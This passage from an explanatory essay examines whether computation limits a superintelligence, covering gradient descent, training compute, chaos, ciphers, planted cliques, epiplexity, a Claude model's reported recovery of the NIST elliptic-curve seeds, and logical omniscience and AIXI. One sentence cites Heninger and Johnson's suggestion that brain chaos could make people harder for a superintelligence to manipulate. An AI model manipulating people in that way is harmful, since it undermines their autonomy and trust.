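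But the failure of the assumption shows only that some method can beat exhaustive search, not which method or how far it will get. The structure that led to human brains might not lead much further. Husfeldt's position requires only that something like this is true, or that the gradient exists but is too hard to find. The second possibility is close to Kalai's suggestion that discovering an efficient mind might take an infeasible amount of computation.

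### Machine learning as a search for programs

The text of a program rarely provides a useful gradient for a search to follow. Changing one character of a Lisp program usually stops it from running at all, so a search that edits the text at random gets very little feedback. Machine learning avoids this problem by searching a different part of the space of possible programs.

A neural network is a program that does a lot of simple arithmetic with a long list of numbers called weights. The programmer decides how the arithmetic fits together, and each choice of weights gives a different program. Changing one weight slightly usually changes the output slightly. Husfeldt complained that nobody had labelled the library's shelves. Neural networks in effect rearrange some of its programs so that those with similar weights sit close together and usually behave alike.

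Gradient descent is the standard way to choose the weights. The programmer starts with random ones, runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The computer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process.

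Take a network with a single weight w that multiplies its input. The right answer for the input 2 is 6, and the loss is the square of the error, (2w − 6)².

1. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is 4(2w − 6) = −16, so w should go up.
2. Moving w by a tenth of the slope takes it to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64.
3. The new slope is −3.2, which takes w to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03.

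The search is approaching w = 3 without having listed the alternatives. With a trillion weights, finding the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a trillion runs of the network. A method called backpropagation works backwards through the arithmetic and finds them all with about as much computation as two extra runs. Mutation and selection have no equivalent, since an animal that dies young leaves no record of which genes to change, or in which direction.

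Theory does not guarantee that this will work in general. *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, 1988) considers a network with two units that each output yes or no based on the inputs, and a third that combines their outputs. It proves that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples perfectly is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, every fast training method will fail on some sets of examples, even for this tiny network.

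Engineers need much less than Blum and Rivest required. They want a low loss rather than a perfect fit, they can use a bigger network if a small one won't learn, and their examples come from the world rather than from an adversary who wants training to fail. Blum and Rivest concluded that using simple networks would not avoid the difficulty of perfect training, and that it was important to find a network that suits the problem. Nobody can fully explain why gradient descent works as well as it does on very large networks, but there is now a lot of evidence, mostly experimental, that it does.

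A language model such as ChatGPT gets its feedback from text that people have already written. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually comes next. So each token in the training data gives feedback on one small piece of the answer, as in the first row of the table, but training uses that feedback to correct the program rather than a book.

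*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) traces most of what modern AI can do to this one process. The essay, by OpenAI's chief scientist, includes the scores of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on computer code kept out of their training, where a lower score is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026) reports a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason reliably in steps. At about 0.76, the models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently, although nobody had designed the score to measure mathematical ability.

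After learning to predict, models go through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which they learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's prediction scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Almost all the company's progress in those years came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. This weakens the idea that all progress comes from improving one score, but it doesn't support Husfeldt's argument, because the later stage is also machine learning.

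Husfeldt's own sample question, proving the Riemann hypothesis, is a fair test. The volume that imitates Einstein would presumably fail it, as Einstein would have. Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026). Machine learning is a much better path than Husfeldt expected, but this doesn't settle whether it leads to his monster, which would have to beat the best people at practically everything.

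### What it costs to find a program

Husfeldt insisted that any forecast about the monster should start from the growth of computing resources. The usual measure for AI is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, compares one FLOP to a single calculation on a pocket calculator. A trained model is a program, and the FLOP used in training are the computation it took to find that program.

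The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Husfeldt's imaginary computer, running since the Big Bang, would have taken 4.4 × 10²⁶ steps, which happens to be close to the amount of computation a company would use to train one model ten years later. A step and a FLOP are slightly different units, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate is quite uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague. But even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of three, the two figures would be within a factor of four of each other.

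With that budget, exhaustive search cannot finish listing all 13-character programs. In about the same number of steps, gradient descent found a program that holds conversations, writes software and solves mathematical problems. The difference comes from structure and feedback.

Growth in computing power still mattered a lot. The training runs from 2010 that Epoch AI lists used between about 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, and training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since. Husfeldt's computer would have needed 16 billion years to train Grok 4. Someone who judged machine learning by what it could do in 2015 was judging programs found with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train Grok 4.

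The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also seems to be falling. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said this month that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less. Even 10²⁶ FLOP is under a quarter of Husfeldt's count. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

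### Writing the book

Writing a book takes a language model far less computation than training it did. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one more or less at random from the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. At about four characters per token, one of Borges's books takes about 330,000 rounds. A model with a trillion weights needs about two operations per weight for each token, so the whole book takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Husfeldt's computer could do that in about 21 years. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes as many operations as writing about 760 million such books.

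The model writes a book one token at a time and never compares complete books. Each token rules out nearly all the books that were still possible, and training has made it likely that the remaining ones are readable. The model can also use everything it has written so far, which helps the last chapter agree with the first. A token that looks good now may still cause trouble later, so a model that plans or revises will usually do better than one that writes straight through. A readable book is still far from a great one, and in *AI #196*, Mowshowitz says that AIs are still remarkably bad at writing.

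A model can write a readable book that isn't true, because the first stage of training rewards it for predicting what people wrote. True statements are often easier to predict. If hundreds of chemistry texts contain "heat the mixture", a model will seldom write "beat the mixture". But if the training data don't include an obscure eighteenth-century clockmaker's birth date, a model asked for it can still produce a plausible one, such as 14 March 1742, because it was trained on millions of others. The sentence will read well whether or not the date is right, and more computation would not supply the missing information. The model could write "I don't know" instead, but biographies rarely contain that sentence, so imitating them does little to teach it.

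Such mistakes barely affect the score that guides the first stage. Mint's *Explained* (2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists one drawback of the score: it does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Reinforcement learning can reward true answers, but only where they can be tested. Testing is quick for a mathematical proof but may take years for a new drug.

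## How can the data contain an answer that no one can compute?

A clockmaker's missing birth date is a limit of information, because the data doesn't contain it. A message in a good cipher already contains everything needed to read it, so the obstacle is computation. People often confuse the two when they ask how much a very intelligent machine could work out from very little data.

### The third frame of a falling apple

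In *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He was describing a Bayesian mind, which holds many hypotheses at once and shifts probability between them as evidence arrives.

The claim comes at the end of a story about a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker at one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, and no more arrive for ten years. During that time they guess that the bits are a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and later pictures confirm this. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently.

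He hedged the claim about the apple by saying that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's theory would also fit. He also said that no mind can expect one more bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining probability.

That limit alone doesn't refute him. Three frames from a cheap webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits a pixel, hold about 22 million bits. Most of those bits describe the colour of the apple or repeat the previous frame, but a physical law that fits on a page needs only a few thousand. However, the frames don't favour Einstein over Newton, because the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion near the Earth's surface. That is less than a nanometre in a fall of one metre, and a webcam pixel covers about a millimetre. The machine would need some other reason to consider relativity,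 such as its mathematical neatness.

Finding the right hypothesis takes computation. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and needs infinite computing power. No physical machine can check them all, since even Lloyd's universe-sized computer could only list all programs up to 56 characters long. The people in the story instead use mathematics they already have, as Einstein used a geometry that Riemann had invented decades earlier.

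### A reply and its critics

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes the "maximum inference", everything that follows from the data, from the much smaller part that a mind could infer. The author doubts that three frames contain enough information to discover gravity, but grants it for the sake of argument. A map determines the shortest route through all its cities, but finding it by trying every route would take far too long (the travelling salesman problem).

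The author argues that any discovery takes a series of steps, and that a mind can skip some of them only by using knowledge it has already acquired from somewhere. On this view, intelligence is mostly a store of reusable ideas. For example, a child who has memorised the multiplication table no longer has to multiply by repeated addition. The author strongly expects that a machine could become superintelligent, but argues that it could not do so from nothing in an instant.

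This supports claim 1 but not claims 2 or 3. It also gives very little idea of how many steps a discovery needs. Every discovery has some minimum, but it might be small. The author admits in footnotes that computer scientists have rarely proved such minimums, and that the work of discovering gravity might grow only in proportion to the data.

Readers of the post criticized this gap. One cited AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started with only the rules of chess and became the strongest player in history after an afternoon of playing against itself. The author replied that playing millions of games takes a lot of processing. That is true, but it changes the claim, because AlphaZero needed no outside data beyond the rules, and a machine with enough hardware can do that much processing in an afternoon.

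Another reader agreed that learning has limits but expected them to be far above what humans manage. Multiplication has limits too, this reader wrote, but nobody should bet on all of human civilisation to beat a ZX81, a home computer from 1981, at multiplication. The author had given no reason why learning should be different. I think this is the best objection because it shows how far claim 2 is from claim 1.

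A third reader argued that evolution cannot give a newborn much stored knowledge, because the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte. The author had not known the figure and conceded that it was surprising, but noted that a cell does a great deal of work to turn that gigabyte into a person.

### Answers that the data leave out

The post gives a simple example of a question that no intelligence could answer. If someone has three siblings, and the first is male and the second is female, what sex is the third? The information given doesn't determine the answer, so the best possible response is a probability of about one half.

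Chaos produces the same kind of ignorance less obviously. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and so could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that a real mind has only approximate measurements, whose small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system.

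Suppose the state of a system is a number between 0 and 1. Every day, the system multiplies it by ten and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3141592 becomes 0.141592 and then 0.41592. An observer who has measured six digits can predict the leading digit for the next five days. By the sixth day, none of the measured digits remain, so the observer knows nothing about the state. A measurement ten times as precise extends the prediction by one day, and a measurement a million times as precise extends it by six.

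The arithmetic is simple, so a faster computer wouldn't help. The state on the first day determines the state a year later, but the measurement of that first state doesn't, because it contains some error. Better instruments can't remove the error completely, since Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

An observer can still predict averages. In the example, each digit will come first on about a tenth of the days for almost any starting number. Similarly, a forecaster can describe a typical July without knowing the weather on a particular afternoon. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves drift unpredictably. They think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable even to a superintelligence, which would make people harder to manipulate. They have evidence that single neurons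 can behave chaotically, but they say how much this affects what a person does is an open question.

There may be little room to do better than humans on tasks of this kind, as claim 2 says. But that is because information is missing, and Heninger and Johnson expect plenty of room to do better on many other tasks.

### Two ways to hide a message

Ciphers show exactly how the two limits differ. A one-time pad is a key of random letters, as long as the message, that the sender uses only once. The sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z. The key XMCKLQ turns ATTACK into XFVKNA, but the key UBQGAX turns DEFEND into XFVKNA too.

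Every six-letter message has exactly one key that produces this ciphertext, and all 309 million keys are equally likely. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every key, but would only end up with a list of every six-letter string. The one-time pad hides the message because the ciphertext contains no information about which of those strings was sent.

It is also inconvenient, because the two sides must share a key as long as all the text they will ever send. Most encryption therefore reuses a short key. The most widely used such cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Its smallest version has a 128-bit key, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

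Shannon worked out in the 1940s how much text an eavesdropper needs before only one key fits. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits (log₂26), while English is much more predictable and carries roughly 1.5 bits a letter. So only about one in 2³·²ⁿ strings of n letters reads as English. With a 128-bit key, about 2¹²⁸ ÷ 2³·²ⁿ wrong keys turn the ciphertext into English by chance.

| Letters intercepted | Wrong keys that give readable English |
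|---|---|
| 10 | about 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 20 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 30 | about 4 billion |
| 40 | about 1 |
| 50 | about 0.0000000002 |

Shannon called the crossing point the unicity distance. Here it is 128 ÷ 3.2 = 40 letters, less than a line of text. Beyond that point, the ciphertext determines the key and the message. (If the sender stores each letter in eight bits, as computers usually do, each encrypted letter reveals more about the key, and about 20 letters are enough.)

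Finding the key by trying every possibility would take a computer about ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ keys a second, which is hundreds of times the age of the universe. Grover's method would cut the search to about 2⁶⁴ steps, but a quantum computer doing a billion steps a second would still need nearly 600 years.

Physics permits the search, since a gram of matter computing at Bremermann's limit could try every 128-bit key in under a second. But nobody can build anything remotely like that, and each extra bit of key doubles the work. Trying every 400-bit key would be too much even for Lloyd's universe-sized computer.

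A codebreaker might also find a shortcut. The cipher AES-128 scrambles each block of text in ten rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview to find a new attack on a version with fewer rounds. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack covers seven rounds and requires an impractical amount of specially chosen text. It doesn't threaten any system in use. But nobody has proved that the full cipher has no shortcut, and it is considered secure because everyone who has looked for one has failed.

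### Easy to do and hard to undo

Cryptographers base such ciphers on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time program can compute f(x) from x, but no polynomial-time program has more than a negligible chance, given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, of finding an input that produces the same output. A chance is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the input length.

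Multiplying prime numbers is a familiar candidate. Anyone can multiply 7,907 by 7,919 on paper and get 62,615,533. No other pair of primes gives that product, so it determines the two primes, but recovering them by hand takes much longer. When the primes have several hundred digits, the best known methods for ordinary computers would take far too long. A large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly, which is why cryptographers are looking for replacements. One proposed replacement, a signature scheme called HAWK, is much weaker than its designers believed, as Anthropic announced along with the attack on AES.

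One-way functions require more than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time program could reverse any function that is easy to compute, since checking a proposed input is quick. Even if P and NP differ, the hard cases might be rare, and a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. These stretch a short random string, called a seed, into a long one that no polynomial-time test can tell from real coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. A page of code and a 128-bit seed could produce a trillion bits that look like noise to anyone without the seed.

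In the apple example, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to guess the physics of our universe quickly, partly because that physics is not very complicated in an absolute sense. But a short law can be impossible to find in practice. In a universe that ran on a pseudorandom generator, the inhabitants could record data for billions of years without learning anything, even though the data determined the law. Our universe is evidently not like that in every respect, since Newton and Einstein discovered some of its laws.

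Finzi and colleagues tested whether a neural network shows the same asymmetry. They used rule 30, a cellular automaton that researchers believe is hard to reverse. It updates a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The network learned to predict the row after eight steps as accurately as possible, but it kept falling short of the best possible score when it had to work out the earlier row from the later one.

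### A hidden group among a million guests

Such gaps also have sources other than secrecy. Suppose a million people are at a party, and a coin flip has decided for each pair whether they know each other. Then someone secretly picks k guests and introduces them all to one another. The planted clique problem is to find that group from the complete list of who knows whom.

The largest group of mutual acquaintances that forms by chance among n guests will have about 2log₂n members, or about 40 for a million guests. A somewhat larger planted group can be distinguished because no other group is that large. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) notes that no procedure, however long it runs, can identify a much smaller planted group among those that form by chance.

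So the data contains a group of slightly more than 40. Finding it by trying every group of 40 would take about 10¹⁹² checks. Cleverer versions of exhaustive search take much less time, but their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

Fast methods need a much bigger group, and a simple count suggests why. An ordinary guest knows about 500,000 others, with a typical variation of about 500 either way. Belonging to a planted group of k adds about k/2 acquaintances. When k is 40, the extra 20 are too few to stand out from that variation. When k is 1,000, the extra 500 are as large as the variation, and a method that combines evidence from many guests can detect the group. In general, fast methods start to work when k is around √n.

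The exact figure depends on how long the program can run. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) describes a way to find smaller groups by running longer. A program guesses a few members of the group and looks only at the guests who know all of them. Each correct guess halves the crowd and leaves the hidden group almost intact, but most guesses are wrong, so the program has to make many. With the older methods the paper reviews, finding a group half the size takes about n times as much work.

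Kunisky and Mao found methods that need less computation. The table gives their bounds for a million guests, leaving out constant factors that could be large. The bounds describe how the work grows as n increases, so they are only a rough guide for any particular party.

| Size of the hidden group | Steps, earlier methods | Steps, Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 332 | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
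| 152 | 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 76 | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The last figure is smaller than the number of operations used to train Grok 4, so for a party of this size, the gap between 40 and 1,000 depends partly on how much computation is available. The gap widens as the party grows. With a trillion guests, chance produces groups of about 80, while √n is a million.

Most specialists believe that no polynomial-time method works when the group is much smaller than √n. This belief concerns typical cases, since coin flips decide who knows whom, whereas the NP-hardness of Sudoku concerns worst cases. Researchers have shown that several broad families of algorithms fail below that size, but nobody has ruled out all algorithms, and several other hardness conjectures were disproved this autumn.

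### Measuring what an observer can use

Mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much one thing reveals about another, doesn't account for the computation needed to extract that information. Suppose a general is equally likely to attack or wait, so an enemy needs one bit of information to know which. The enemy intercepts the general's 100-letter order, encrypted with AES. Only one key decrypts it into readable English, so by Shannon's measure the ciphertext contains practically all of that bit, but an enemy who can't find the key learns nothing from it.

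Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the observer. It starts with V, the family of prediction methods that the observer can use. A method's surprise is −log₂p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any method in V achieves without seeing the data X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it achieves after seeing them. The V-information is the difference:

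I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

An enemy without the key can do no better than a 50–50 forecast before or after the interception, so the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For an ally with the key, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0, so the V-information is 1 bit. If V includes every possible method, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

In Shannon's theory, no processing of a message can increase what it reveals about the general's plan. Processing can increase V-information, however, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses decryption as the example. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is no contradiction, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. This is a formal version of Turing's point that a mind doesn't see all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

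Finzi and colleagues object that the definition limits the time an observer takes to use a prediction method, but not the time needed to find it. If the general uses the same key every day, a very fast program with that key written into it can decrypt all the orders. A family V that contains every fast program contains this one too, so the measure counts a bit as available to the enemy even though the enemy has no way to get it.

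Their own measure, epiplexity, separates the part of the data that an observer can learn from the part that looks random. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can say that every outcome is equally likely. A pattern such as 010101 has little of either. The output of a pseudorandom generator counts as almost entirely random for a polynomial-time observer, even though a short program and a short seed produced it.

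In theory, this definition also allows the program that contains the general's key, which adds only 128 bits. The measurements are stricter, because Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and count the computation for both training and using a network toward a single limit.

In one of those experiments, the network was given a row of 32 cells with h of them hidden, and had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. The hidden cells put h bits out of reach, and the network's average error settled at this information limit of h bits. But the computation it needed to reach that limit grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if it had learned to try all 2ʰ ways of filling in the hidden cells and discard those that didn't fit.

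Epiplexity also makes sense of AlphaZero. The rules of chess and the training program are both short, so Shannon's theory and Kolmogorov complexity imply that the trained network contains almost no information. Yet the network takes megabytes to store and plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information for an observer with limited time. A mind with unlimited time would gain nothing from the practice games, because it could work out the best moves from the rules.

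The measures are still new. Epiplexity is hard to calculate exactly, so the published values are estimates that depend on the networks and training methods used. A high value also does not guarantee that what a network has learned will be useful for any particular task.

How random something looks can also change when the observer learns where it came from. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A learner who sees only the simulated prices has a lot to discover, but most of that can disappear once the learner has the program's code. In October, a good guess about a program had much the same effect on a set of numbers that had puzzled cryptographers for 25 years.

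### The elliptic-curve seeds

Many secure internet connections depend on elliptic curves, equations whose solutions can be used to build digital signatures. In 2000 the US standards institute NIST adopted several curves derived from 160-bit seeds, which the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had searched for seeds that gave curves with a secret weakness.

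According to rumour, an NSA mathematician named Jerry Solinas made the seeds by hashing English sentences, which means putting them through a function meant to be one-way. Solinas died in 2023, and that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 to whoever recovered the sentences, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. He described the task as a password-cracking challenge. A searcher would guess a sentence, hash it, and compare the result with the published seeds.

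Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model solved the puzzle in under half an hour. The model ignored the story about the sentences and guessed that the programmer had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s. It then wrote a program that compared 34 possible set-ups with the seeds. In several seeds, the leading bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, a pattern with a one in 5,810 chance of arising by accident. The pattern pointed to lrand48, a generator in the standard library of the C programming language.

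Lrand48 is not a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator. It keeps a hidden 48-bit number, and at each step it multiplies it by a constant and adds another constant. Anyone who knows the hidden number can run the process backwards. For some seeds, Claude found the hidden number by trying the possibilities. For others, where the seed preserved less of each output, it used a standard algorithm called LLL to reconstruct the number from fragments. It then ran the generator back to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock.

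The ten starting times Claude recovered fall between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on 16 August 1997. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the method reproduces all 160 bits of the seeds.

There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit seeds. A year has only 31.5 million seconds, so someone who guessed the generator, the clock and the year would have about 6 × 10¹⁰ candidates to check, counting the first 1,842 numbers from the run for each second. An ordinary computer could check them in a few hours at most. The chance that any of them would match a given seed by accident is about 4 in 10³⁸, so a match could not plausibly be a coincidence.

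The huge number measured the work required by a search that ignored how the seeds were made, so it overstated the puzzle's difficulty. Nobody could have known from the seeds alone how much less work a better search would take. Any claim that an answer is out of reach because no one has found a fast method is uncertain for the same reason. A properly chosen AES key is safer because it comes from a good source of randomness, so an attacker can't exploit a careless programmer's habits to guess it.

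Claude did not explain the seed of one curve, B-163, whose origin is still unknown. The seed may have come from a generator that nobody has thought to try, or from a truly random source, in which case no shorter explanation exists.

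## How should a mind reason when thinking has a cost?

An eavesdropper who intercepts 50 letters of an English message encrypted with AES almost certainly has enough information to determine the message. Standard theories of knowledge and probability imply that the eavesdropper already knows the message, because these theories assume that thinking takes no time or effort. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

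### Knowing every consequence

Epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge, usually counts a person as knowing a statement if it is true in every possible situation that fits their information. On this definition, everyone knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in every situation. People also know everything that follows from what they know, because it holds in every situation that fits their information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would then also know all the theorems.

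Probability theory also requires this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. Nobody has computed the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π, but the definition of π determines it. A reasoner who follows the rules must therefore give the correct digit a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. Giving each digit a one-in-ten chance breaks the rules, though it is hard to see what else a sensible person could do without computing the digit.

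One defence of the theories is that they describe what a person could know in principle, but this leaves out the activity of reasoning. Aaronson, following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, notes that a logically omniscient person would have no reason to think about facts they already knew, yet philosophers spend most of their time doing so.

### Checking 138 beliefs

One standard for reasoning is that a person's beliefs not contradict one another. A truth table can check this, but each additional independent proposition doubles the number of lines. Suppose someone believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that the dam will not break. The table has four lines, one for each combination of rain or no rain and break or no break. At least one of the three beliefs is false on every line, so they are inconsistent.

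The philosopher Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. In 20 billion years, his generous figure for the age of the universe, it could check just under 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. A truth table for 138 independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would not have finished. With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, it would not finish even the table for 137 propositions.

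Cherniak guessed that a person's mind contains about three million items, most of them memories, assuming that people learn something new every waking minute and forget nine-tenths of it. That is far above the limit of 138, but that limit applies only to truth tables, which search exhaustively. Checking consistency is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no fast method works for every set of beliefs. Practical solvers still handle many engineering problems with a million propositions, because those problems have a lot of structure. Beliefs probably do too, since what someone thinks about the dam has little to do with what they think about their grandmother's birthday.

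The demand is even harder to meet when beliefs contain words like "every" and "some". Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one such statement follows from others. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of whether philosophers' ideal agent was supposed to make such decisions too.

### How much logic does a believer need?

Cherniak's own answer was to require less of a rational mind. An earlier paper, *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981), discusses a scene in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and the owner runs to save the photograph. The trick works because Holmes can predict her actions from her beliefs and desires.

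Cherniak concluded that a believer must draw some of the sound inferences that seem useful, but not necessarily all of them. No human draws every useful inference, so requiring all of them would mean that no human has beliefs. But if none were required, any behaviour would fit any set of beliefs, and we couldn't use beliefs to predict what people do. Suppose someone lives below a dam, wants to live, and seems to believe that it is raining and that rain will break the dam. If they never conclude anything from this, they don't really have those beliefs.

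He thought all finite creatures were in the same predicament, even one that could use a whole galaxy's resources until the end of the universe. This is claim 1 in the language of epistemology. But "some" is vague. Evnine (2001) replied that there are particular logical abilities that every rational creature must have. Even if that is right, nobody could use a list of compulsory inferences to decide when to stop thinking about a hard problem.

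Aaronson connects knowing that something is true with knowing how to work it out. He suggests that knowing an answer often means having a method that answers all questions of that kind in a reasonable time. In an example he borrows from Stalnaker, most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few can quickly find the prime factors of 1,591. A person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring, which would explain how someone can know one answer and not the other even though both contain the same information.

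A reasoner can have all the consequences of this kind of knowledge without being omniscient. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham listed some basic operations and rules for combining them, such as feeding the output of one calculation into another. Together, the operations and rules generate exactly the functions that a program can compute in polynomial time. A reasoner who knew how to use all of them would still have no fast method for computing any other function.

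However, as Aaronson admits, such a reasoner could never learn a new fast algorithm, because it would already have them all. He replies that people may have an ability without knowing it, which leaves some of the original problem unsolved. It is also unclear which family a question belongs to. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs both to a hard family, whether a given number has smaller factors, and to a very easy one, whether a number ending in 0 has smaller factors.

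### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Theorists have also worked out how to reason if computation costs nothing. Solomonoff induction, the ideal behind Yudkowsky's falling apple, predicts the next item in a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far. A program of length |p| bits gets a weight of 2⁻|ᵖ|, so the total weight of a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2⁻|ᵖ| over all programs p whose output begins with x.

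Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit them. A 20-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints these ten digits and then only ones. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent.

If a computable process generates the data, the method soon predicts almost as well as someone who knew the process from the start. But no program can carry it out. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) describes this as the method's main drawback. A program that has printed nothing for a million years might print 0101010101 tomorrow, and Turing proved that there is no general way to tell whether it will. A computer can run more programs for longer, adding each one's weight when it prints the data. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it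 still is.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this from predicting to acting. His imaginary agent, AIXI, chooses an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. Before each action it considers every computable kind of environment, giving more weight to simpler ones. It works through every sequence of actions and observations that might follow and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

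AIXI is even less computable than Solomonoff induction. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no program can approximate its choices, even in the weak sense of eventually settling on the right one. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. A program can keep improving its estimates of both, but it may never learn whether they are tied or one is slightly better. Leike and Hutter avoided this problem by accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best, and they changed the definition of value to deal with an infinite future. A program can then approximate the agent, but it still cannot know when its current answer is good enough.

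AIXI also doesn't consider environments that contain another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that these environments are too hard to compute to be included. An ideal reasoner that ignores how much computation its thinking takes therefore cannot correctly describe a world that contains another reasoner like itself.

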